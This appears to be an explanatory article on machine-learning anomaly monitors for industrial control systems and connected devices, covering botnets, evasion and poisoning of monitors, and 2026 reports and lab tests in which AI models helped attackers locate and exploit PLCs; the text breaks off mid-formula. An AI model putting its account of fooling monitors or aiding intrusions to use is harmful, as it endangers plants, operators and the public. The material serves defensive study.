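# Machine-learning monitoring of industrial control systems and connected devices, and attacks on the monitors

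## What are industrial control systems and connected devices, and what does it mean to monitor them?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that run an industrial process, such as purifying water or generating power. Control systems are a type of operational technology (OT), which is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, unlike the information technology (IT) used in an office. OT also includes building heating and railway control. Early control systems ran on isolated networks with specialised hardware. Today many use the same cables, protocols and internet connections as ordinary computers, so an intruder can reach them from far away.

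Monitoring here means checking the equipment's measurements or network traffic and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. Often, engineers train a machine-learning model on data from normal operation, and the model scores how far new observations depart from that data. The field is large and has grown fast. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 publications on industrial intrusion detection and counted 130 new detection methods in 2021.

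### One control loop

Lamberts and colleagues use a water tank as an example. An inlet valve fills the tank, and the plant must keep the water between a minimum and a maximum level, say 50 and 80 centimetres.

A sensor measures the level and sends the number to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves or motors in a fixed cycle. The PLC compares the number with two limits, called set points. It commands the valve to open at 50 centimetres and to close at 80. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the water. Once it opens, the level rises, the sensor reports the new level and the cycle repeats. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this arrangement a closed loop in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, because the output affects the input. A PLC has only a few milliseconds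 to read all its inputs, run its logic and write its outputs, according to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021).

Operators use a screen called a human-machine interface. It shows the tank level, the state of the valve and any alarms, and lets them change a set point or send a manual command. A database called a historian stores the readings. Where a utility has many tanks across a region, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects their readings in one control centre.

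The people in that control centre see the water level only as the sensors report it. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Luo, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the physical state a sensor measures from the value it sends, and the command a controller issues from what the actuator then does. Most of the detectors it reviews work from the transmitted values and commands, not from the physical quantities. If an attacker makes the sensor report 60 centimetres while the tank stands at 80, the PLC leaves the valve open, the screen shows 60, the historian stores 60 and the tank overflows.

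### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the physical equipment at level 0 to the company's business systems at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and agencies from five other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology. They matched examples of established and potential AI uses to the levels. The table below lists those uses alongside the parts of the water example.

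| Purdue level | Typical equipment | In the water example | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Level sensor, inlet valve | Supplying data for training predictive models or for finding significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The PLC that commands the valve | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
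| 2: local supervision | SCADA systems, operator screens | The screen that shows the level | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | The store of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Billing and planning | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data to detect threats |

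The models used at levels 0 to 3 are mostly predictive models trained on measurements. Large language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

The model places a "demilitarized zone" between the plant's levels and the business levels, a buffer network through which all traffic between the two sides should pass. Conti and colleagues report that real plants rarely follow this rule, mainly because it is hard to implement or because the company paid little attention to security when it built the site. Someone who gets into an office computer may therefore be able to reach the controllers.

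Two developments have added to the connections. Industry 4.0 is the effort to link factory machines, sensors and business software so that production can respond to live data. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday and industrial devices with a network connection, such as cameras, routers, meters and sensors. A vibration sensor on a pump, for example, may send its readings straight to a cloud service, bypassing the intermediate levels. Much of what follows applies to household devices as well as factories, although a hijacked camera and an overflowing tank cause very different kinds of harm.

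### Why ordinary security fits badly

Offices defend their computers with antivirus software, automatic updates and encrypted connections, and replace them every few years, but most of these practices don't carry over to an industrial plant.

The age of the equipment is one obstacle. NIST puts the usual lifetime of IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15, sometimes longer; Lamberts and colleagues give figures of up to 30 years. A utility may still run a controller from the 1990s on an operating system that the vendor stopped patching long ago. Even when a patch exists, the vendor and the plant must both test it thoroughly, and the plant must then schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Rebooting, the standard remedy in an office, can halt production or remove control of a dangerous process. Some vendors' licences and service agreements also forbid third-party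 security software, and a plant that installs it anyway can lose its support.

The protocols are a more basic weakness. Modbus, which dates from 1979 and is still one of the most widely used industrial protocols, has no authentication in its original form, so a device that receives a well-formed command cannot check who sent it. Of the eight industrial protocols that Conti and colleagues compared, only DNP3 offered any encryption, integrity protection (a check that nobody has altered the message) or authentication in its original version.

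Secure versions of these protocols exist, but few plants use them. MeriTalk quotes the US agency CISA as saying in February 2026 that secure versions had been available "for over two decades", although the dates that Conti and colleagues give for individual protocols run from 2006 to 2020. CISA interviewed operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the reasons they gave. Upgrading a component to communicate securely can cost as much as the component did. Certain messages that protect electrical equipment must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators doubted that older processors could sign them in time. They also worried that an expired certificate, the digital credential that vouches for a device, might cause the network to drop a critical safety message. These fears are reasonable,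 because a lost message can do more damage in a plant than a stolen one. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) concludes that industry will be working around insecure protocols for decades because the devices last so long.

Small devices are also limited by memory. *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, 2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, sorts devices into classes by how much memory they have. Class 0, which includes tiny sensors and tags, has far less than 10 kibibytes of working memory and far less than 100 kibibytes for program code. A laptop with 8 gibibytes has more than 800,000 times as much working memory. According to the draft, Class 0 devices generally cannot be secured or managed comprehensively in the traditional sense, and most need a larger machine to communicate safely on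 their behalf. That machine is often a gateway, a local computer that connects small devices to a wider network and can also run a monitor for them. Class 1 devices, with about 10 kibibytes of working memory and 100 kibibytes for code, can support security functions, but only with software written for their size.

Consumer devices are often insecure for simpler reasons. Manufacturers have shipped cameras and routers with the same factory-set password on every unit, and many owners never change it. Updates may stop after a few years or never arrive, and some hardware cannot be updated at all. The draft has a category for such devices, which can only be discarded. Attackers have built botnets, large groups of hijacked devices under one controller, from equipment with these weaknesses.

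Monitoring is attractive because it requires few changes to old equipment. A monitor can use a copy of the network traffic, or readings that the historian already collects, without modifying the PLC. The operators CISA interviewed thought continuous monitoring and dividing the network into segments had more predictable costs than secure protocols and were easier to justify. But a passive monitor doesn't stop what it detects. It alerts a person, who then has to judge whether the alarm is real.

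### Signatures, anomalies and the data behind them

A signature-based detector compares what it observes with patterns of known attacks. An anomaly detector learns normal behaviour and scores how far new observations depart from it.

Signatures produce few false alarms for known attacks but are of little use against new ones until somebody updates the list, as *An Experimental Study of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection for OPC UA* (2026) explains. Using machine learning to write the patterns doesn't remove this limit. Lamberts and colleagues describe a system that extracts features from each Modbus packet, such as its source, destination, length and the set point it carries, and trains a classifier on packets labelled harmless or malicious. Such a classifier needs recorded attacks to learn from, and few operators will let anyone attack a working plant to obtain them.

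Normal data is far easier to get, since the plant produces it all day. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) gives this as a main reason anomaly detection appeals to industry. It also helps that industrial processes are repetitive. One method that Lamberts and colleagues describe searches a long record of normal operation for rules that always hold. In the tank, one such rule is that the level is below the maximum whenever the inlet valve is open. Any violation of the rule triggers an alarm, even if no one has seen that attack before.

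A monitor that looks for anomalies depends on learning normal behaviour correctly and on that behaviour staying the same. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) stresses that performance depends heavily on whether the training data represents the real range of harmless behaviour. A monitor trained only on winter data may raise alarms all summer. Plants also change as filters clog and engineers adjust set points, and this drift tends to increase false alarms. An anomaly also isn't necessarily an attack. A worn pump and a sabotaged one can produce the same readings, but the plant operator needs a mechanic for the first and an incident team for the second. Luo and colleagues count faults among the things a detector should find, while Lamberts and colleagues leave them out as a separate problem.

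A monitor can use network traffic, process data or both, whatever its detection method. Network traffic consists of the messages between devices, including who sent what to whom and how often. Process data consists of levels, flows, pressures, temperatures and the states of valves and pumps. A network monitor can catch an unknown computer issuing commands before they have any physical effect, but it may miss an intruder who uses a legitimate operator's workstation to send a valid command at the wrong moment. A process monitor catches physical effects regardless of how the attacker got in, but only after they begin, when a tank may already be filling. Conti and colleagues describe "stealth" attacks, which are troublesome for process monitors because they disturb the process only slightly, within its normal limits, while wearing out equipment or reducing output over a long time. Because the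 two kinds of data cover different attacks, a plant that can afford to monitor both has good reason to do so.

### Measuring a detector

An anomaly detector produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Researchers summarise the result with a few ratios. To illustrate them, suppose a detector monitors the tank for 10,000 minutes, about a week, and an attack is under way during 100 of them.

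| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack minutes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal minutes | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real: 80 / (80 + 99), or about 45%.
- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the detector catches: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 57%. The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low.
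- **False-alarm rate** is the share of normal observations that the detector wrongly flags: 99 / 9,900, or 1%.

Some papers report specificity, the share of normal observations that raise no alarm, which is 99% in the example. *A Comparative Study of Recent Advances in Internet of Intrusion Detection Things* (2026) lists it beside the false-alarm rate, though each is one minus the other. Accuracy, the share of all minutes that the detector classifies correctly, is the least trustworthy figure. It is 98.8% in the example, but a broken detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

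A false-alarm rate of 1% produces 99 false alarms in a week, or about 14 a day, from a single tank. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If the attack lasts 10 minutes instead of 100, the same detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, catches 8 attack minutes and wrongly flags about 100 normal ones, so precision drops to about 7% and F1 to about 14%. Test recordings usually contain many attacks in a short time, but a real plant may go years without one. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to compare expected false alarms with the base rate of true ones, and warn that erroneous alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

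### What an attacker can aim at

Attacks in this field have three targets, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion. One is the physical process, where the attacker wants a tank to overflow, a pump to wear out or the power to fail. Another is the device. An attacker may take over a camera to use its network connection, or reprogram a PLC or overload it until it stops responding, without caring about the physical process. But attackers often reach the process through the device, and Conti and colleagues describe physical damage as generally the last step in an attack that began on the network.

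Installing a learned monitor gives attackers one more target. Evasion means shaping an attack, or the data reported during it, so that a trained detector scores it as normal. Poisoning means corrupting training data or model updates so that the detector learns the wrong patterns as normal. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) places evasion in the deployment stage and poisoning in the training stage, and leaves attacks on the computers that host a model to conventional cybersecurity. By that division, an intruder who switches off the monitoring server has attacked a device, while one who replays yesterday's normal readings as the tank overflows has both attacked the process and evaded the monitor.

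## How are these devices attacked, and what has AI changed for the attacker?

Most people who hijack a camera or a router want its internet connection for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of devices together send a website more traffic than it can handle. Hijacking devices on this scale takes little skill, and criminals did it for years without AI. Damaging an industrial process is harder because the attacker has to understand both the controllers and the machinery they run. AI matters most for these attacks because a model can supply some of the expertise the attacker lacks.

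### Botnets of cameras and routers

Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016, spread by guessing passwords. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a built-in list of about 60, most of them factory defaults. If a pair worked, the operators' servers installed Mirai on the new device, which then started searching as well. The botnet grew exponentially at first, infecting about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, and peaked at about 600,000. Mirai ran only in working memory, so restarting a device removed it, but the device was soon reinfected unless the owner had also changed the password.

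In September 2016, attackers used Mirai to send about 620 gigabits of traffic per second to the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime. A month later they attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the network addresses of websites, and Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became unreachable for hours in parts of the United States and Europe. By then Mirai's author had published the code, and other criminals have been adapting it since. Many of its descendants also use known software flaws to get into devices whose passwords are not on the lists they try. These flaws stay useful for years because many devices never receive the fix.

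In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. They had infected more than three million devices, mostly IoT equipment such as video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets*. The operators sold access to other criminals, who could then launch attacks without technical skill. Court documents allege that Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, KimWolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000. Some attackers demanded payment from victims, and some victims reported losses and repair costs in the tens of thousands of dollars.

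The U.S. Justice Department put the largest of these attacks at about 30 terabits per second. Cloudflare, a company that filters hostile traffic for websites, measured one at 31.4 terabits per second in November 2025 and attributed it to Aisuru and KimWolf. That was about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs, although it lasted only 35 seconds. If three million devices shared the traffic equally, each would send roughly 10 megabits per second, about as much as two high-definition video streams use, and its owner might not notice.

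KimWolf and JackSkid also reached devices that a firewall would normally hide. A home router usually blocks connections that start from outside, so a search like Mirai's usually misses the devices behind it. Synthient, a firm that tracks botnets, found that KimWolf got around this through residential proxies, services that sell access to home internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from a household. Where a proxy service failed to restrict its customers, they could also contact other devices in the same home, so one untrustworthy device on a network could expose a camera behind the router.

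American investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers that the operators had used, while Canadian and German police targeted the people behind the botnets. These actions left the devices with the same passwords and flaws, so another group could take them over.

### Television boxes with a built-in backdoor

A new password or an update would have protected many of those devices, but not the television boxes in the botnet that Google disrupted in late October 2026. They left the factory with a backdoor, a hidden means of remote access. More than 1.3 million Android devices had it, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). Google was highly confident that the manufacturer, the Shenzhen company Videostrong, had deliberately installed the backdoor and sold access to criminals.

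The backdoor was part of the firmware, the permanent software that runs a device. It could switch off Android's built-in check on apps, install programs without the owner's knowledge, capture the screen and map the home network. Criminals mostly used the boxes as residential proxies or to fake views of online advertisements. The security company TrendAI counted 1,472,554 infected devices across 206 models between June and October. Most were television boxes, but the backdoor also turned up on karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth devices. Google took down the servers that controlled the botnet, but The Hacker News reported that the backdoor is still on the boxes and that owners cannot remove it themselves.

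An anomaly detector may also miss the backdoor in such a box. The detector usually learns a device's normal behaviour by watching it for a while after the owner plugs it in. The backdoor is already contacting its operators during that period, so the detector may learn those contacts as normal. It could still catch a later change, such as a sudden rise in proxy traffic.

### Attacks that caused physical damage

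Attacks on industrial controllers have been much rarer. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, altered the programs of Siemens controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The controllers ran the centrifuges too fast and too slowly, while the operators' screens showed normal readings that Stuxnet had recorded earlier. Analysts estimate that about 1,000 centrifuges broke. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Its makers had to know which controllers and motors the plant used and how much stress the rotors could bear. In a far simpler attack in January 2024, intruders sent commands to heating controllers in the Ukrainian city of Lviv over Modbus, which has no authentication. The controllers then reported false measurements, and the system pumped cold water. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days in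 freezing weather, according to the security company Dragos.

The Lviv case shows that an attacker who can reach an unprotected controller may not need a sophisticated attack. An AI model makes the biggest difference when the attacker does not know the equipment and would otherwise have to find a specialist.

### AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, Department of Energy and Environmental Protection Agency) issued an advisory about attackers who were using AI in this way. The advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), lists five controller families as targets, from the old S7-200 to the S7-1500, including versions that run safety functions. Stuxnet attacked two of these families, the S7-300 and S7-400. The sectors most affected were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and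 commercial facilities.

According to the agencies, the attackers first used commercial internet-scanning services to find controllers that were reachable from outside. They had AI write scripts using public information about the controllers and a freely available software library. They got into devices that had default passwords or almost no login protection, then read and wrote data in the controllers' memory with tools disguised as ordinary monitoring software. AI also let them revise their code quickly as they tested it on different controller models.

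The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying targets, improving their tools and preparing to disrupt operations later. Writing to a controller's memory is more worrying than scanning, because the memory holds values that the controller's program uses, such as set points. But the agencies reported no overflow, outage or broken machine, and listed physical harm only as a possible result of unauthorised access. They named no group, gave no number of affected sites and did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. The advisory is good evidence that attackers use AI to prepare, but it doesn't show that AI has yet helped anyone cause physical damage.

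The warning came two weeks after dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions aimed at PLCs, allegedly involving Iranian attackers, according to Greig (2026), *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*. The agencies did not link the Siemens activity to Iran or to those intrusions. Greig also quoted Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, as saying, "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time". Frenos sells security testing for industrial systems, but the agencies similarly wrote that AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to produce a working attack script.

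In another case, in January 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Dragos examined the threat to the utility's control systems and found that the attacker had relied heavily on AI tools. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, pointed the attacker towards industrial equipment. A model can help intruders on an office network recognise a control system and understand why it matters, which they may not be able to do on their own.

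Many of the defences in the advisory are old, such as keeping controllers off the internet, installing patches, setting passwords and restricting who can program the devices. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA also told operators to record a baseline of legitimate behaviour and investigate departures from it. Their examples include connections from computers that engineers don't use for programming, changes to a controller with no matching work order, activity at night, and timing too regular for a human operator. The attackers' disguise makes some of this harder, because a historian reads values from a PLC all day and a malicious script that only reads can produce similar traffic. Which computer the script runs on and when it runs may reveal more than the messages it sends.

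Some owners don't know they need any of this. A contractor may have set up remote access to a controller years ago without telling the plant that anyone on the internet could reach it.

### Laboratory tests of AI against industrial equipment

In 2026, several companies tested how far current models can get. Their tests measured different abilities, which partly explains why the results seem to vary so much.

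Researchers at Forescout, which sells security products for connected devices, had a working attack on one model of PLC and asked Claude to adapt it to another model from the same manufacturer. Claude succeeded after eight hours, at a cost of $536, according to Security Affairs' *$536 and 8 Hours*. That figure doesn't include the time of the experts who had to guide it. The process was fragile and left the controller permanently unusable, as Kovacs (2026) noted in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*. That result would be a failure for a spy who wants to stay hidden, but it might satisfy a saboteur, since a plant that loses a controller may have to stop.

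*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that water utilities use such controllers, so the choice of equipment was realistic. But Forescout pointed out that attackers had already disrupted American water utilities through controllers exposed to the internet, without any sophisticated attack program. Spending $536 would therefore have gained an attacker very little at those sites.

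The consulting firm Booz Allen reported much more independent behaviour in October. In its isolated industrial laboratory, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised point at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). They navigated unfamiliar systems, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment.

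The perfect score is striking, but it covers only eight scenarios, which the company chose. Even if they were a random sample of real situations, eight successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%, by the usual 95% standard. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 industrial security assessments and three industrial security laboratories. In a broader test of 18 American and Chinese models, the firm concluded that a leading model could take over a whole network without human direction, and that Booz Allen's own countermeasures cut the success of AI attackers by more than 95%. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* mentions a new product in the company's AI security line alongside those findings. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but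 it is a reason for someone without a commercial interest to repeat them.

Frenos, Proctor's company, gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps to a specified goal, but not to carry them out. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers regarded as frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) reached 36.2%, and the best American one reached 5.2%.

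Frenos did not disclose which models it tested, so outsiders cannot tell why the scores vary so widely. Some of the low scores may reflect refusals rather than inability, and an attacker may find a way around a refusal. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, also told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly simple program to guide the models, and that a better one might have improved the results. But even a sound plan can go wrong on real hardware, as Forescout's dead controller shows.

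*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on realistic practice versions of ordinary computer networks, where they had to find a way in, explore and spread from machine to machine. The systems completed a substantial share of the tasks, but their results varied from run to run, and they often failed at long sequences of steps after breaking in. They also entered honeypots, decoy machines that exist only to expose intruders, and left warning signs when defences were active. The results are from June and models have improved since, but the warning signs are encouraging for anyone who runs a monitor.

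An isolated laboratory is the only responsible place to let an AI attack industrial equipment, but it lacks some of the obstacles an attacker would meet in a working plant. Operators may notice a pump starting by itself. Many plants also have mechanical protection, such as relief valves, that works whatever the controller commands. Wiring and settings reflect decades of undocumented changes. An attacker who can move a machine must also do more to damage it. In the water tank, an intruder who opens the inlet valve still has to keep it open, and keep the operator from seeing the level, until the tank overflows.

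Laboratory tests can also make attacks look harder than they are. A real intruder can spend weeks on work that a test allows only hours for, and a neglected plant may have no monitor at all. Government laboratories could help settle how hard real attacks are, since they own large test systems and don't sell security products. Anthropic has given one of them, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, access to Claude for research that uses the laboratory's own physical equipment.

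Together, the tests make it hard to argue that industrial systems are safe because few people understand them. They provide less evidence of how often an AI attack on a defended plant would cause damage, because nobody has published a test with a real process, real operators and an active monitor.

### Laws against weak defaults

Governments have begun to require better security from manufacturers. Under a California law in force since January 2020, a connected device that accepts remote logins should have its own preset password or make the user set a new one. Under the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, which took effect for consumer devices on 29 April 2024, each unit must have its own password that is not easy to guess, or the user must set one. The manufacturer must also publish a contact for reporting security problems and state how long the product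 will receive security updates. Importers and retailers may not sell products that break the rules. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

These duties would have closed Mirai's main route into new devices. They require a manufacturer to announce how long it will provide updates, but they don't set a minimum period. They cover only consumer products, so manufacturers can still ship industrial PLCs with a universal password.

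The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most hardware and software that can connect to a network, including industrial controllers. Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. They must also provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Intrusion detection systems fall into a stricter class that requires an outside assessment. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

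The Act became law in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. New wireless devices have had to meet some security requirements since August 2025 under EU rules for radio equipment.

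A password rule doesn't stop a manufacturer from deliberately planting a backdoor. The Cyber Resilience Act would make it illegal to sell a device with such a backdoor. It also puts duties on importers, who are easier to fine than a factory in another country. Its effect will depend largely on whether authorities check cheap devices that arrive by post from online marketplaces.

Neither law does much to protect devices already in use. The British rules apply to products supplied since April 2024, and nobody has to recall or repair older ones. The EU's reporting duty also covers products sold before the main deadline, so a manufacturer must report attacks on an old camera and inform affected users, but the Act does not oblige it to fix the flaw. The other requirements apply to an older product only if someone substantially modifies it after the deadline. Identical spare parts are exempt, which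 helps plants that keep old machines running. A controller bought in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet these requirements, and with a 15-year working life it could still be running in 2042.

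## How does a monitor learn the normal behaviour of a physical process?

A plant that keeps an unprotected controller until 2042 can still check whether its readings make physical sense. For example, water shouldn't disappear from a tank that has no leak, and a running pump should produce flow. A monitor may represent these relationships as an equation, a boundary around past readings or a neural network, and that choice largely determines which attacks it misses.

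### The SWaT test plant

Researchers most often test process monitors on recordings from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It purifies five gallons (about 19 litres) of water a minute, according to Goh, Adepu and colleagues' *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*. Kaspersky's *swat testbed* lists six stages: raw water intake, chemical disinfection, ultrafiltration, chlorine removal with ultraviolet lamps, reverse osmosis, and cleaning of the ultrafiltration membranes. Each stage has its own PLC. The plant has 25 sensors, which measure quantities such as tank levels, flows and pressures, and 26 actuators, mainly pumps and valves.

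The main recording dates from December 2015 and covers 11 days of continuous operation. The plant ran normally for seven days, and the researchers attacked it during the other four. They launched 41 attacks, according to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, but five had no physical effect, so most studies count 36. The researchers intercepted messages on the plant's network and changed sensor readings or commands before they arrived. Of the 36 attacks, 26 tampered with one point in one stage, and the rest involved several points or stages.

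Some attacks replaced a reading with a false constant, such as a flow of zero. Others changed a reading gradually, for example by raising the reported level of the first tank by 1 millimetre every second. Many switched a pump or valve at the wrong time. One attack both held the first tank's inlet valve open and reported a constant level of 700 millimetres, so the tank could overflow while the operator's screen looked normal.

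### Rules and equations

The most transparent monitor is a list of physical rules that must always hold, such as a minimum flow behind an open inlet valve. In *GeCos Replacing Experts* (USENIX Security 2025), Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues collected 63 rules that experts had written for SWaT. They dropped 16 that raised many false alarms and 14 duplicates. The remaining 33 detected 53% of the attacks, with three false alarms.

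Rules written by hand cover only the relationships that somebody thought of, and a complete model is much harder to write. Wolsing and colleagues mention that experts from Singapore's public utility spent months trying to derive one for SWaT and failed.

An equation can detect more than a rule because it predicts a number. The level of a tank changes by inflow minus outflow, divided by the area of the tank. Subtracting the predicted level from the reported one gives the residual, and the size of the residual is the score. GeCo, the detector that Wolsing and colleagues built, finds such equations automatically. For each reading, it tries sums and products of up to three other readings and keeps the combination that best predicts the next value. For SWaT's first tank it found:

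next level = 1.0 × level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

With the level in millimetres, the flows in cubic metres an hour and one reading per second, a factor of 0.192 corresponds to a tank with a cross-section of about 1.45 square metres, so the program had in effect worked out the tank's size from the recording. An engineer can check this equation against the real tank, which is hardly possible with the weights of a neural network. But an equation tests only whether the readings agree with each other, so the residual stays small if an attacker falsifies the flow and the level consistently.

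### Learning from the pattern of past readings

According to *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), process engineers were already using principal component analysis (PCA) to monitor plants in the early 1990s. PCA relies on readings in a plant moving together. If two sensors measure the level of the same tank, for example, their normal readings fall along a diagonal line when plotted against each other. PCA finds that line. For a plant with 51 readings, it finds the few directions that account for most of the normal variation.

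PCA gives two scores. The first, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between a new point and the nearest point on the line. If the sensors read 60 and 80 centimetres, the nearest point is 70 and 70, so the error is 10² + 10² = 200. Two readings of 120 have no reconstruction error because they are equal, even if the tank is only 100 centimetres high. The second score, Hotelling's T², covers this case by measuring how far the point is from the mean along each direction in which the data normally vary. It squares each distance, divides it by the usual variance in that direction and adds up the results.

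PCA assumes that the relationships between readings are linear, but two readings may move together when a valve is open and independently when it is closed. Basic PCA also scores each moment separately, so it can miss abnormal readings that would be normal at another time of day.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can handle more irregular patterns because it draws a flexible boundary around the normal data. It measures the similarity between a new point and selected training points as exp(−γ × distance²), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The score is a weighted sum of these similarities minus a fixed offset, and a negative score means the point is outside the boundary. To account for changes over time, engineers usually treat a window of consecutive readings as a single point. The SVM still misses trends longer than the window, and a sudden but legitimate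 change can fall outside the boundary.

An isolation forest detects unusual points by how easily they can be separated from the rest. It builds many trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen sensor until every point is alone. The score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate a point and c is the number expected for data of that size. A point isolated after the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and one isolated after very few scores close to 1. Because each split uses only one sensor, the method is good at finding extreme values but weaker on unusual combinations of ordinary ones, such as an open valve and zero flow, which may each be common but should not occur together.

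### Neural networks that rebuild or predict readings

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds them. After training on normal data, it should rebuild normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is usually the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt readings. This resembles PCA's reconstruction error, but the network can also learn curved relationships. Because of this flexibility, a large autoencoder may also rebuild readings from an attack accurately, which keeps the score low.

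*An Attention-Based Deep Generative Model for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Macas, Wu and Fuertes, 2024) uses a variational autoencoder, which estimates how probable the readings are instead of producing a single reconstruction. The threshold varies with the state of the plant, because normal operation can produce high scores in some states.

Other networks predict the next reading. A recurrent network processes readings in order and keeps a summary of earlier ones. The most common type is the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which has gates that control what it retains. Luo and colleagues treat prediction error and reconstruction error as separate kinds of score. A prediction error can expose a normal value at the wrong time, such as a pump that starts when the tank is nearly empty. But the network predicts from the readings it receives, so if a falsified tank level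 rises slowly enough, the predictions rise with it and the errors stay small.

Newer designs change how the network predicts or reconstructs sensor readings. A graph neural network learns which sensors help to predict one another, while a transformer relates each moment in a window to all the others. Both still produce residuals that someone has to turn into an alarm.

If a monitor simply added up dozens of residuals, the noisiest sensor would dominate the total. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure that scales the residuals by how much they normally vary and how they vary together. An error of 5 millimetres then counts for more on a steady sensor than on a noisy one.

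### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is usually set from the model's scores on normal data that it did not train on. *PhaseNet++* (2026) used the 99th percentile of those scores on SWaT, so 1% of the normal windows exceeded the threshold. If the plant later behaves the same way, the false-alarm rate should also be about 1%.

At one decision every 30 seconds, as in Blakely's tests, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% gives about three. Meeting the stricter limit requires a higher threshold, so the monitor misses more small deviations.

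A cumulative sum (CUSUM) eases this conflict for deviations that last. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts "stateless" tests, which compare each residual with the threshold separately, with "stateful" ones, which keep track of earlier residuals. CUSUM is stateful. It starts at zero and updates a running total S after each reading:

S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + |r_t| - b)

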